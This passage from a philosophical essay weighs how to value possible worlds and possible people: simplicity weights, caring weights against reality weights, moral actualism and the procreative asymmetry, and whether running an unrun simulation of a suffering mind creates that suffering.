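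If Anna cares about all structures, she also cares about one that is just like the prisoner's world except that its machine spares the prisoner if she *refuses* to pay. If she gives the original world weight w and the other weight v, paying gains 20w − 20v across both. When the weights are equal, the gain is zero and she should keep her $10. She needs to give different structures different weights to get any guidance. She couldn't give them all the same weight anyway, because there are infinitely many and the total would be infinite.

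In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai lists four things that the weights might measure.

| What a world's weight measures | Which worlds are real | Dai's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is the real one | Only one | We know nothing about how one world came to be real |
| Belief that I am in it | All | Before observing anything, I have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't be equal |
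| How real it is | All, to different degrees | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| How much I care about it | All | This seems arbitrary too, but perhaps I am allowed arbitrary values |

Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem with all four readings. The weights should represent total ignorance, because the agent has not yet observed anything, but any particular set of weights already contains information. Evolution might have built some knowledge of the world into our starting beliefs, but then we would have to ask what evolution started from. He leans towards the last reading because arbitrary weights are least of a problem for it.

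Others have raised the same worry about reality weights. *Why does physics exist* notes that a theory on which everything exists looks simple until someone asks "Why that measure and not a different one?" In *Our Mathematical Universe*, a review of Tegmark's book, Peter Woit calls a measure on the space of all mathematical structures nonsensical. *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* raises a moral difficulty. People have used existence to decide what matters, but they can't if every possible world exists. The post argues that the ratio that would replace existence "just can't be what matters".

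In Dai's last row, all the worlds are still real, so an agent who accepts that view doesn't need to care about anything unreal. Caring weights alone don't remove the claim that the worlds exist, so anyone who wants to drop that claim has to do so separately.

### Weights set by simplicity

The usual proposal is to give more weight to simpler worlds. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program. If its input is a string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the string begins with a particular program of n bits is 1/2ⁿ. A world whose shortest program has 100 bits therefore gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of a world whose shortest program has 110. *Solomonoff induction* predicts by starting from these weights and updating on what the observer sees. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* gives the example of a law under which the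 sun rises every day until 1 June 2026 and then never again. The law fits all the evidence up to that date, but the exception makes its program longer, so the law gets less weight.

These weights leave most ordinary reasons in place. Feeding a hungry child would be harmful in a world where food turns to poison tomorrow, but describing that world takes an extra rule, so it gets little weight. In the prisoner's case, however, a machine that spares him if Anna pays and a machine that spares him if she refuses take about equally long to describe, so the weights w and v are nearly equal. An agent who cares about every structure according to its simplicity therefore has almost no reason to pay, unless something distinguishes his world from the one with the opposite machine.

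Caring less about people because their physics is complicated may seem unfair. Dai has suggested a way to describe the same weights as equal concern. It treats every infinite string of bits as a world and divides concern equally among the strings by halving it at each bit. A larger share of the strings begins with a short program than with a long one, so simple worlds have more copies. Scott Garrabrant defends his own weights in this way and says they are as close as he can get to measuring all worlds equally.

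What counts as equal depends on the machine that reads the strings. Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Suppose that on an ordinary machine the laws of physics take 100 bits, and the same laws with Bigfoot next door at this moment take 150. The version with Bigfoot then has 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times less weight. But someone could build a strange machine with Bigfoot-next-door in its programming language. Both versions would take 100 bits on that machine, so the friend's 50% would be correct.

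Defenders of simplicity weights answer that any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program first. Changing machines therefore changes the weights by a limited factor, and with unlimited evidence the predictions agree. Matolcsi replies that he doesn't have unlimited evidence and has to decide now whether to open the door.

Paddy Leahy thought the whole procedure suspicious. *Re: White Rabbit vs. Tegmark* (Finney, 2005) quotes a message in which he says that we can get any answer we like by picking the right measure. He suspects that if our universe were obviously very complex, people would publish papers defending "natural" measures that favor complexity. This is a serious problem for reality weights, since there is supposed to be a fact about which measure is right and nobody has said how to find it.

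### A utility function for every universe

Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* shows what it would take to define concern for all structures exactly. Kosoy represents each universe as an infinite string of 0s and 1s and averages utility over all the strings, giving simpler strings more weight. The example is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The agent wants *gliders*, small patterns that move across the grid.

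At first the agent's goal makes sense only in the Game of Life. To extend it, Kosoy fixes a way of reading any string as a history of the grid, including histories that break the rules. The new utility function rewards gliders in the regions where the rules hold. The agent can then look for the Game of Life inside any universe, such as on a computer in ours, and try to fill the grid with gliders. The choice of reading makes only a limited difference, much like the choice of machine.

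Kosoy suggests that people's values similarly concern an inborn picture of the world, made up mostly of humans, their feelings and their dealings with each other. An agent with our values would care about anything that has a short translation into that picture, such as a biological human or a computer emulation of a brain, and would never need to determine which string is the real one.

Under this construction, an agent whose utility function was meant to discount the distant future still ends up caring a good deal about it. The agent gives little weight to events late in a string, but an event late in one string comes at the start of another, and the agent cares about that string too.

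When Dai asked which machine was the right one, Kosoy answered that only the product of weight and utility might have meaning. Changing the machine would then amount to changing what the agent values. Probability and utility can be traded against each other in the same way without changing an agent's choices, but a realist about credences will still want to know which part of the product is belief.

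### People who are easier to find

Simplicity weights can apply to places within a world as well as to whole worlds. The shortest program that produces Anna's experiences must contain both the laws of her universe and a *pointer*, the information needed to find her in it. Suppose a hermit lives exactly at a planet's north pole, so that a pointer to him takes 60 bits, while a pointer to a man in a suburb on the same planet takes 70. If both have the same headache, the hermit's counts 1,024 times as much. *PSA* (2026) proposes doing without such weights and lists this among their very counterintuitive results.

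Dai questioned a similar result in Kosoy's system. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, and a moment that comes such a number of seconds after a universe begins gets far more weight than a random moment around the same time. Dai saw no reason to care more about the easily described moment. Kosoy replied that each universe exists in many instances, because other processes simulate it, and that more of these simulations contain the parts that are easy to locate. Dai then asked why only the output should count. A machine that prints a universe's history from some late moment onwards still has to compute everything before that moment, and if those hidden computations also count, the easily described moment loses most of its advantage.

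Kosoy also has a practical reason for giving less weight to places that are hard to locate. If every place counted equally, Kosoy argues, *Boltzmann brains*, conscious minds formed by chance arrangements of matter, would dominate our utility. Because they are scattered at random, a pointer to any one of them is very long, so weighting by simplicity nearly eliminates their contribution.

Someone who treats the numbers as caring weights can say that the hermit and the man in the suburb matter equally. She then needs another reason to disregard the Boltzmann brains, and it will be hard to find one that treats every human being alike without seeming ad hoc.

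Dai suspects that simplicity limits how much we can care about a world, rather than determining how much we should. To care specially about one complicated world, a person must be able to single it out, and a brain holds only so much information. Our concern therefore can't differ too much from simplicity weights, whatever we value. This would explain why the weights look reasonable without implying that the hermit's headache matters more.

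### Beliefs as degrees of caring

Garrabrant uses simplicity weights but denies that they measure how real anything is. He believes in the mathematical multiverse, and he thinks no part of it exists more than another. He prefers simple worlds instead of believing that they are more likely. His concern is unconditional, since he says his preferences would be the same if our universe were the only thing that existed. He would still want the laws of mathematics to produce creatures with long, happy lives from simple beginnings.

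In a sequel, *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, he applies this to a biased coin. He says he cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. Most people would instead say that he believes the coin has a 90% chance of landing heads. He would rather receive a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, and $1 after heads is worth as much to him as $9 after tails, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. This doesn't mean that he wants the coin to land heads.

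If beliefs are just degrees of caring, someone who gives heads 50% seems to have different preferences rather than to be mistaken. Garrabrant tries to avoid this result by dividing beliefs the way we divide desires. We want some things for their own sake and others because we think they will help us get those things, and we can be wrong about whether they will help. Similarly, a *terminal belief* is a basic weighting of worlds, and an *instrumental belief* is one a person holds because she thinks it follows from her terminal beliefs. The person who gives heads 50% starts from a general preference for simple worlds and concludes that this coin will behave like most coins, but she overlooks the fact that Garrabrant chose it for a thought experiment. Her instrumental belief is wrong because it doesn't follow from her terminal beliefs.

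This works for errors of reasoning, but it can't show that a starting point is mistaken. A commenter asks about someone who cares only about universes where God exists. The reply is that she should act as if God exists, and that she isn't objectively wrong as long as her idea of God is consistent. The commenter objects that the universe we live in either has a God or doesn't. Another participant thinks we live in every universe that fits our experience, not in one particular universe.

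Another question in the comments is how caring weights could apply to the 10,000th digit of pi, since no world has a different digit for anyone to care about. The reply keeps ordinary probabilities for mathematical uncertainty and uses caring weights only for uncertainty about where one is in the multiverse. On this view, Anna's 50% for a coin measures how much she cares, but her 50% for a digit she hasn't calculated measures what she believes. She would use both numbers the same way when betting, so the view needs an account of why they measure different things.

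### Whether caring explains order

If every possible experience happens, some version of Anna is about to see purple pumpkins fall from the sky. In *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Benja Fallenstein, writing as Benya (2014), asks why our experience is so orderly. One answer is that orderly experiences also occur, and ours happen to be among them. Anna can ignore the pumpkins when she plans her day because they fall only in worlds she cares little about.

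This explains why she doesn't carry a helmet, but not why she has never needed one. According to a commenter, most complicated worlds don't look simple, so finding ourselves in an orderly one should still surprise us enormously. Garrabrant replies to the general worry by asking what "unlikely" means here. To call an orderly experience unlikely, we need a measure on the worlds, and he denies that there is one apart from his own caring. The reply is consistent, but it gives up an advantage of reality weights. If simple worlds were more real, we could expect to find ourselves in one.

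Daniel Kokotajlo objects in the comments that rearranging one's values could rescue any theory. Suppose someone believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. In a big enough universe, infinitely many copies of him live in solar systems with such a teapot. If he says that those copies matter most to him, his belief will fit his choices as well as Garrabrant's belief fits Garrabrant's choices. Garrabrant accepts that there is no principled difference between the two positions, at least objectively. He compares his preference for simplicity to his judgement that killing is bad, which remains true from his point of view even if someone else disagrees.

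Kokotajlo then imagines that scientists disagree about which simplicity weights to use and that the weights give different predictions for a particle collider experiment. Ordinarily, the result would show that one side was wrong. But if the weights are caring weights, the losing side can say that they turn out to live in a more complicated world and never predicted otherwise, so the experiment can't refute them. I find this the most damaging objection, because scientists do treat such a result as evidence against a view.

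Kokotajlo also doubts that Garrabrant values simplicity. He bets that if someone proved there was an objective measure favouring simple worlds, Garrabrant would go back to valuing every world equally. Garrabrant agrees that the objective measure would replace his own and that he would not count simplicity twice. Someone who valued simplicity for its own sake would presumably still give simple worlds extra value on top of their greater reality. So Garrabrant's weights seem to be a substitute for an objective measure that he thinks does not exist.

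### Bigfoot and worlds that get no weight

Under the caring-weights theory, the friend who gives Bigfoot 50% is mistaken if his number doesn't follow from his own starting point. He has looked into many rooms and found Bigfoot in none. If he shares the usual preference for simple worlds, he has made a mistake, and Anna can explain it to him. But if he cares as much about worlds with Bigfoot behind this door as about all the others that fit his evidence, the theory gives no grounds for calling his 50% a mistake.

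When the friend opens the door and finds the room empty, he needn't admit an error. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* has a comment saying that someone who finds he is not in an important world should work to improve the most important world he can still change. If the friend gives Bigfoot the same 50% at the next door, and the one after that, we can at least infer that he cares about whichever worlds have Bigfoot behind the next door. Most of us would call that a delusion, but the word doesn't apply if his 50% is a caring weight.

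In the comments on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a reader asks why he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything goes his way, since infinitely many such worlds exist and they require no work from him. Dai asks whether the reader would start putting all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved that every possible world is real. If he wouldn't, Dai argues, he already cares more about simple worlds. The reader agrees that this is a good point but says he tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it failed. He takes his memories as evidence about the kind of world he will go on living in. That is hard to express if there is no fact about which world he will go on living in.

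Dai's question shows what people care about, but not that someone who gave our world no weight would be irrational. On Garrabrant's theory, he wouldn't be. He could watch a child drown in front of him, agree with us about every physical fact, and walk on because she belongs to a world he doesn't care about. Garrabrant can only call him callous, while someone who believes in a single real world can also object that the child is really drowning and he acts as though she weren't. How much this matters depends on whether moral criticism is weaker than factual criticism, and someone as sure as Garrabrant that killing is wrong may not think so.

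### Hearing that everything exists equally

Fallenstein thinks it likely that all mathematical structures exist and that none is more real than the others. Suppose a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in such a multiverse and had better deal with it. If the hypothesis is true, this is about to happen to some version of each reader, in a world whose description needs extra bits to specify the voice.

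A commenter points out that a voice from the sky announcing that they did *not* live in such a multiverse would be just as disorderly as one announcing that they did, and Fallenstein agrees. The commenter would bet on a hallucination or a prank in either case.

The example of the voice tests a plan in which Anna would act as though existence makes a difference until she experiences one obviously disorderly event, and only then start acting on caring weights alone. Under strict simplicity weights, this is a bad plan. If describing the voice takes 1,000 extra bits, the worlds without it matter 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, and in those worlds she would be following the wrong theory.

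Fallenstein still finds the plan rather good. A world with a single strange event and otherwise simple laws seems only somewhat less important than one without any strange events. But if existence does have an objective meaning, it matters enormously whether Anna really gets a tomorrow or a car really hits her today. To use made-up numbers, suppose she is 90% confident that nothing is more real than anything else. If she is right, she loses 1 unit of value by acting as though existence mattered. If she is wrong, she loses 100 by ignoring it. Her expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if she acts as though existence matters and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if she ignores it, so she should act as though it matters.

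The argument compares values under two very different theories, and Anna might reasonably doubt that one unit means the same thing under both. But it gives a reason to keep studying reality weights, even to someone who thinks they are probably a confusion. Fallenstein suggests that we might discover a hidden contradiction in the idea of "all possible programs", so that no program computes the experience of falling pumpkins. Existence would then determine more than the measureless picture allows.

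### Caring about dramatic worlds

Matolcsi rejects both reality weights and Garrabrant's preference for simplicity. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he says that ranking worlds by simplicity appeals to him about as much as ranking them by how dramatic they are, with 1/2 of the weight going to the most dramatic world, 1/4 to the next, and so on.

He imagines hearing a voice from a burning bush. It tells him that this is the most just and merciful of all worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and explains convincingly why such a world contains evil. He asks whether he would walk away because he had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds. He thinks it is cheating to weight worlds by simplicity from the start, because simplicity became appealing only after people saw how well simple laws explain this world.

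His own proposal is to divide his concern among many weightings, each with a fixed share. One weighting might cover every point of space and time in a universe and receive 2% of his concern. If he learned that space contained a hundred times as many stars as he had thought, the share would still be 2%. Fixing the shares keeps an infinite universe from outweighing everything else he cares about.

Matolcsi gives simplicity only about 0.1% of the weight and nearly all the rest to weightings such as drama and beauty. He still acts more or less normally, because he considers where he has influence. A very dramatic world would probably have dragons that defy gravity. Someone who sees only orderly physics can affect the dramatic worlds only if some odd story is true, such as a god in one of them who tests people by putting them in orderly places. Matolcsi gives such stories a weight of at most 0.1%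 and cuts that to a quarter because they are unnatural. His influence through them is about 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25 ≈ 0.00025, compared with 0.001 for the worlds he values for their simplicity. Influence through the stories is therefore 20% of the total.

He lowers this to 10% because he seems to live at an unusually important time for worlds like ours, and then to 1% because he has so little idea how to help the others. He admits that the numbers are "kind of made up". He concludes that in practice he should put a little more effort into becoming wise and good, and maybe call his grandparents slightly more often.

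This is a better account of observed order than a bare preference for simplicity, because what Matolcsi sees affects what he does. But his figure of 0.1% for the odd stories looks like a probability, since it is about whether orderly worlds really offer a way to help dramatic ones. He could answer that it is the share of the dramatic worlds, by his own weighting, in which the story holds. Either way, his account depends mostly on the size of the number, which he chose by analogy with his own liking for simplicity.

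### Adding up every world

*PSA* proposes using neither kind of weight. It starts from Toby Ord's paper *Evaluating the infinite*, which is about number systems in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. With such numbers we could, in principle, add up everything we care about across all possible worlds and compare the totals. To predict what we will see next, we would count all the computations that lead to our present observations and find what share of them continues in each way.

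The attraction is clearest in a case like Lewis's infinitely many drowning children, where one more rescue did not increase the total. In these number systems, it adds one. Nobody's life counts for less because it is hard to locate or because its physics is complicated.

A commenter objects that counting can't replace probabilities even for a biased quantum coin, which has two possible results with unequal chances. The reply is that a quantum multiverse is one mathematical structure, and within it the method can use a weighted integral, as physicists do. Unlike simplicity weights, however, the proposal doesn't explain why we are not Boltzmann brains.

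A bigger difficulty is that an infinite sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose there are infinitely many worlds where the prisoner gains 20 units if Anna pays, and infinitely many mirror worlds where he loses 20 if she pays. If Anna alternates between the two kinds as she counts, her running total goes 20, 0, 20, 0 and never settles. If she counts two of the first kind for every mirror world, it goes 20, 40, 20, 40, 60, 40 and grows without limit. If she counts two mirror worlds for every one of the first kind, it falls without limit. Each method counts every world exactly once, but whether she should pay depends on which one she uses.

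*PSA* acknowledges this ambiguity and suggests that the only principled order may be the one in which some universal machine lists the programs. Simple worlds might also occur more often among all possible computations and so contribute more to the sum. Either could bring back a form of simplicity weighting, and perhaps some of its problems. If the order comes from a machine, Anna would have to choose the machine before she could work out whether to pay.

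## People who are never created and simulations that are never run

Anna would not need to add up every possible world if *moral actualism* were true. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines it as the view that our moral reasons concern only the rights and welfare of people who have existed, do exist or will exist. That includes a child born in 2150 but excludes a child Anna could have had but didn't.

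The philosopher W. V. Quine held this view, and according to Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, he needed it because he denied that there are any unrealised possibilities. It is hard to say what a merely possible person would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* uses the example of a child Pope Francis could have had. If nobody could have had different parents, and nothing non-human could have been human, then nothing that exists could have been his child. Possibilists reply that reality also includes merely possible people. The moral question is separate, because someone who thinks there is no such child in any sense can still ask whether the life the child would have had was a reason to create it.

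### When only actual people count

Josh Parsons (2002), in *Axiological actualism*, proposes an *actuality principle*, on which we rank two states of affairs only by how good each is for people who actually exist. He uses it to explain the *procreative asymmetry*, the common intuition that the welfare a possible person would have can be a reason against creating them but never a reason for it. Jan Narveson, whom Bykvist (2024) quotes in *The Existence Puzzles*, expressed half of this intuition by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

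The principle is hard to apply when a choice determines who is actual. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, describes a choice between creating a person called Misery, who is sure to have a miserable life, and creating no one. The choice affects nobody else. Suppose Anna can create Misery by pressing a button, and that Misery's life would be worth −10, where having no life is worth 0. If Anna in fact does b, an actualist who adds up welfare gives an act a the value

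V(a | b) = Σ_i e_i(b) × u_i(a)

Here u_i(a) is how well person i fares if Anna does a, and the existence tag e_i(b) is 1 if person i exists when Anna does b and 0 otherwise.

| What Anna in fact does | Value of creating Misery | Value of creating no one | Permissible acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates Misery | 1 × −10 = −10 | 1 × 0 = 0 | Creating no one |
| Creates no one | 0 × −10 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | Both |

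If Anna presses the button, Misery is actual and Anna has done wrong. If she doesn't press it, pressing it would have been worse for no actual person, so pressing it would have been permissible. She presumably refrained because she thought pressing it would be wrong, but on this theory that belief is false because she refrained.

The theory is also a poor guide while Anna is still deciding. Krister Bykvist points out, in a passage Spencer quotes, that she would need to know what she is going to do before she could work out whether it is wrong, and then there would be little point in deliberating.

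In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) argues that problems of this kind show that actualism is false. The conflict is sharper if Anna must create either Misery or a different person whose life would be just as bad. Only the person she creates counts, so whichever one she creates, she ought to have created the other. Hare describes someone in this position as "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do", since there is always a permissible act but it is never the one she performs.

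Some philosophers would object to the 0 in the table. They think existence can't be worse for Misery than non-existence, because if she had never existed, nothing would have been better or worse for her. Spencer replies that a living person can prefer a world in which she was never born, even though she has no preferences in that world. He thinks a world without Misery can likewise serve her actual interests better than the one she is in.

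One way to repair the theory is to judge each act by the people who would exist if Anna did it. Hare calls this *weak actualism*, and calls the version in the table *strong actualism*. Weak actualism sets b equal to a in the formula. Creating Misery is then wrong whatever Anna does, because the act creates the person it harms.

Spencer prefers what he calls *stable actualism*. He argues that a fact can't make an act permissible if the fact would stop being true once the agent did it. Creating Misery ties for best only as long as she doesn't exist, so Anna could never use the permission. Spencer therefore allows an act only if it is best for actual people and would still be best for actual people if Anna did it, as long as some act passes this test. When Anna has to create one of two equally miserable people, neither act passes, and he thinks there is a strong case that both are wrong.

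Gustafsson has found a different problem, in which following strong actualism harms the only person whose welfare it counts. Anna faces two choices in a row. If she stops at the first, Alice is the only person who ever exists, with a welfare of 2. If she goes on, she can either create Bob, which gives Alice 1 and Bob 7, or leave him uncreated, which gives Alice 3. Anna knows that if she went on, she would create Bob, because he would then be actual and a total of 8 is better than 3. But since she stops, only Alice is actual, and at the first choice Alice does better with 2 than with 1. Adding up the welfare of actual people therefore favours stopping, and Alice gets 2 when she could have had 3 in an outcome with the same population. Anna would have aimed for the total of 8 if she had counted Bob at both choices, or for 3 if she had ignored him at both.

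Anna could avoid this result by planning around what she *could* do at the second choice rather than what she *would* do. Gustafsson grants this but describes other cases in which such planning doesn't help.

### Losses in worlds where a person never exists

Melinda Roberts (2017), in *Modal Ethics*, thinks that everyone matters, including people who never exist, but that only some of each person's losses matter. She considers it a mistake to sort people into those who matter and those who don't. A person suffers a *loss* in an outcome if they have less welfare there than they would have had in another outcome that someone could have brought about. The loss matters only if the person exists in the outcome where they suffer it.

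This version of her main example replaces her two groups of people with a small family. Anna has a son and could also have a daughter. If she doesn't have a daughter, her son's welfare is 10. If she has a daughter and makes her do all the work, the son's welfare is 11 and the daughter's is 1. If she has a daughter and treats the children alike, each has a welfare of 6.

| Outcome | Son's loss | Daughter's loss | Losses that count |
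|---|---|---|---|
| No daughter | 11 − 10 = 1 | 6 − 0 = 6, but she doesn't exist | 1 |
| Daughter does all the work | 0 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Anna treats them alike | 11 − 6 = 5 | 0 | 5 |

Both forms of actualism give the wrong answer here. If Anna has no daughter, only her son counts, and he would have been better off with a sister to work for him. An actualist must therefore say that Anna did wrong by not having a child to exploit. Roberts can reply that exploiting the daughter would have been a serious wrong, even though she never exists, so Anna's son can't complain about missing out on the extra unit. Roberts is wary of simply adding up losses, as the last column does, but the sums make it easy to see why having no daughter is permissible.

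Her view also yields the procreative asymmetry. If Anna creates Misery, Misery loses 10 in an outcome where she exists, so the loss counts. If Anna declines to create someone happy, that person's loss occurs in an outcome where they don't exist, so it doesn't count. Neither result depends on what Anna goes on to do.

Ingmar Persson would count a loss both to people who are never created and to simulations that are never run. *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* attributes to him the view that people who never exist are merely possible beings, and that non-existence is worse for them than a good life. The article objects that his argument for this is invalid as stated and rests on false premises. It concludes that we can make sense of our duties about procreation without admitting such beings to "the moral club".

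On Roberts's view, possible worlds matter in judging the actual one, since what would have happened to the daughter affects whether Anna did wrong. But Roberts counts only worlds that people could bring about. A doctor who saves a child's life by amputating a leg does nothing wrong, even though magic saves the leg too in some possible world. Roberts's concern for the daughter is therefore conditional, like the concern of the woman who took a taxi home because she might have crashed. It gives Anna no reason to help a prisoner in a world that nobody could make real.

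It is still unclear for whose sake anyone could regret that a happy person never existed. *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009) argues that it can't be for the sake of the uncreated, because there are no souls waiting to be born, so we must regret a loss to the world as a whole, which does exist. On this account, every reason must come from something actual and be for its sake, but it can concern the welfare of merely possible people. Some readers will doubt that a world can suffer a loss when nobody in it does. Even so, the proposal distinguishes whom a reason is for from whose welfare it concerns, which actualists tend to conflate.

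### If everyone exists somewhere

These arguments all assume that if Anna doesn't create a happy person, that person never exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky questions this in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. He thinks we live in a "Big World", a universe so large compared with the number of possible people that every plausible baby exists somewhere. His reasons are that space may be infinite, new universes may keep forming from old ones, and quantum mechanics seems to him to imply many branches. If space is infinite, he says, anyone's nearest exact duplicate should on average be within 10^(10^29) metres.

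In such a universe, a person we decide not to create here still exists, but more of their lives take place elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes that we should worry less about creating people and more about how well their lives go, and that people already living in our region have a stronger claim on our help than babies not yet born into it. He isn't sure the argument makes sense.

Yudkowsky imagines a universe with 999 babies in happy regions for every one in an unhappy region, and asks whether the happy regions should instead have ten times as many babies with lives a tenth as good. Suppose a happy life is worth 1 and an unhappy one −1. The total is 998 both before the change (999 − 1) and after it (9,990 × 0.1 − 1), but the average falls from 0.998 to about 0.1. Yudkowsky would reject the change, so he cares about something closer to the average than to the total.

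The argument works only if the universe is large compared with the range of possible people, and even an enormous universe might not be large enough. One commenter notes that observations show space to be nearly flat, not exactly flat, and that even an exactly flat space could be finite. Yudkowsky replies that the case for quantum branches is the strongest support for a Big World. If Anna's credence in a Big World is 0.9, and she thinks creating a person with a life worth 10 would otherwise be a gain of 10, the expected gain is 0.1 × 10 = 1. She should create the person only if the loss to people already alive is less than 1. Someone who accepts the procreative asymmetry doesn't count creating the person as a gain of 10 in the first place, so the size of the universe makes no difference for them.

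How lives are counted matters even more. Another commenter objects that if all that matters is that each person exists at least once, nobody in a Big World can make any difference. *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* reaches the same conclusion, and modal realism faced the same charge of indifference. If instead every life counts in full however many duplicates it has, one more happy life here is a gain even if that person also lives elsewhere, and Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't follow.

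His position lies between these. For himself, he wants the highest possible proportion of his future selves to be happy. If Anna applies the same standard to each possible person, some results are hard to accept. Suppose Misery has a disease that makes her wretched wherever she is born. Creating her once more leaves the proportion of her lives that are miserable at 100%, and so by this standard does no harm. Averaging over everybody in the universe would avoid this, because another miserable life lowers the overall average.

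A commenter raises a related problem about people with few duplicates. If a person has ten lives and half are happy, adding another happy one raises the happy share from 5/10 to 6/11, or about 4.5 percentage points. If she has a million lives and half are happy, adding one raises the share by about 0.00005 points. A powerful benefactor who cared about such shares would devote its effort to simulating rare and exotic minds and almost entirely neglect the people around it, who are probably common. This is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion. In an infinite universe, one more life changes no proportion at all, which is a more basic difficulty.

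### Whether running a program creates the suffering in it

A computer file can completely describe a person who doesn't exist. Suppose Anna has a file that specifies a mind, a prison cell and the rules that fix every later state of both. Running the file would simulate one day of a prisoner's severe pain. Nobody has run it, and the question is whether the file already involves any pain. That question doesn't arise for an l-zombie, which is an unrun mind that is unconscious by definition.

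Someone who thinks experience requires physical implementation will say that the file contains no pain, just as a recipe contains no food. Running it would create the pain, so Anna's choice is the same as her choice about Misery, and it would be wrong to run it without a very good reason. She harms nobody by copying the file and rescues nobody by deleting it. If duplicate experiences count separately, a second run creates a second day of pain.

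This view needs an account of what counts as running a program. A clerk could work through the steps with a pencil over several centuries. A machine could also store every state from one run and later play them back in order, without any state producing the next. *Pluralistic Existence in Many Many-Worlds* quotes a suggestion of Yudkowsky's that consciousness may be impossible without "computing an agent made of causes and effects". If that is right, the clerk's work might produce pain, but the playback would only display pain from the original run.

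Others hold that an abstract description is enough for the experience to exist. If Max Tegmark is right that every mathematical structure exists, the prisoner's day exists whether or not Anna owns a computer, and running the file only displays it to her. She might still do wrong by watching someone's agony for fun, but she doesn't add to it. By the same reasoning, running a simulation of a happy life doesn't benefit the mind in it.

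This view could excuse too much, because on Tegmark's hypothesis our own world is also a mathematical structure. If Anna hits her neighbour, a complete description of our world already includes his pain. A defender can reply, as Wei Dai did about programs that contain a copy of the agent, that the neighbour's pain depends on Anna's decision, while nothing in the prisoner's file does. This explains why hitting the neighbour is wrong and running the file might not be. But her decision does determine whether our world contains a computer running the prisoner's mind, so the defender also has to say whether that second occurrence matters.

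On a third view, running the file adds to suffering that already exists to some degree. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests using simplicity weights to measure the degree to which a universe implements a mind. Suppose the prisoner takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, while our laws of physics and a pointer to Anna's computer together take 300. Running the file then multiplies the weight of his pain by about 2⁷⁰⁰. If he already belonged to a simple world that took only 200 bits to describe, running the file would increase that weight by less than one part in 10³⁰.

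On this view, running the file could be almost as bad as creating the pain, or it could be almost harmless. The commenter also accepts that people with arrows pointing at them may be more alive than other people, which is as odd as the result about the hermit at the north pole.

Anna can decide what to do without settling the matter. If she counts the day of pain as 20 and gives even a 10% chance to the view that running the file creates it, the expected harm is at least 2. None of these views gives her a reason to think that running the file would reduce the pain, so she should leave the file alone unless she expects a benefit greater than that harm.

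### What morality could be about

Anna can explain her refusal to run the file in several ways. She might think that morality consists of duties to beings who exist, that it ranks outcomes by how good they would be if real, or that it consists of preferences over every world she could describe, including those that will never be real.

| Account | Running the prisoner's file | Paying to help a prisoner in a world nobody can make real | What Anna can get wrong |
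|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to existing beings | Wrong, because he would exist and could complain | No duty | Who exists, and what she owes them |
| Ranking of outcomes | Wrong, because the outcome would be worse | No effect on which outcome becomes real | How good outcomes are, and which one an act brings about |
| Preferences over all describable worlds | Wrong by her preferences, if they count his pain | A reason, if she cares and his fate depends on her decision | What a description implies, and what depends on her decision |

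The duty account has trouble with choices about which person to create. Suppose Anna can have Ben, with a life worth 3, or Carol, with a life worth 9. If she has Ben, Carol doesn't exist to complain, and Ben has no complaint about a life worth living. Most people still think she should have Carol. Roberts replies that descriptions of realistic cases like this leave out the option of having Ben and making his life better. If Anna could have done that, Ben does have a complaint. Hare suggests asking what is better for whoever fills a role, such as Anna's next child. Carol would do better in that role than Ben. It is less clear how this applies if Anna might have no child at all.

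Ranking outcomes gives the expected answer directly, since a world with Carol would be better than a world with Ben. Davies (1984), in *The Conception of Possible People*, contrasts an impersonal doctrine, that we should reduce misery and increase happiness, with a "person-affecting" one, that we should benefit people and avoid harming them. Someone who ranks outcomes can adopt either doctrine. According to Bykvist, Roberts tries to combine the aim of producing the best consequences with neutrality about creating happy people. On any such ranking, existence matters only because one of the outcomes will be real. Anna's concern for the others is conditional, and she makes a mistake if she pays $10 believing it will save someone when there is nobody to save.

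On the preference account, Anna cannot make this mistake if her concern for the prisoner is unconditional. She can still be wrong about whether his description is consistent, how it unfolds, or whether the machine in his world follows her decision. *Pluralistic Existence in Many Many-Worlds* raises the idea of defining reality as wherever "I should care about what takes place there". It follows from this definition alone that nobody should ever care about anything unreal, but Anna would still have to decide whether to care about the prisoner before she could call him real.

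Anna's preferences can't fully replace her beliefs. In Yudkowsky's version of the problem of wishful thinking, he could care only about copies of himself who win the lottery and then expect to win. Anna can avoid this by keeping what she expects separate from what she cares about, but then she needs a measure other than her preferences to predict what she will see.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. For many of them, a preference about an unreal prisoner can be criticised on the same grounds as any other. It might conflict with Anna's other preferences, rest on a mistake about the description, or disappear when she thinks it over. If none of these applies, they can still dislike the preference and argue against it, but they can't say that she has missed a fact about how much the prisoner matters. They can't say this about a neighbour who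 knows everything Anna knows and keeps his $10, either.

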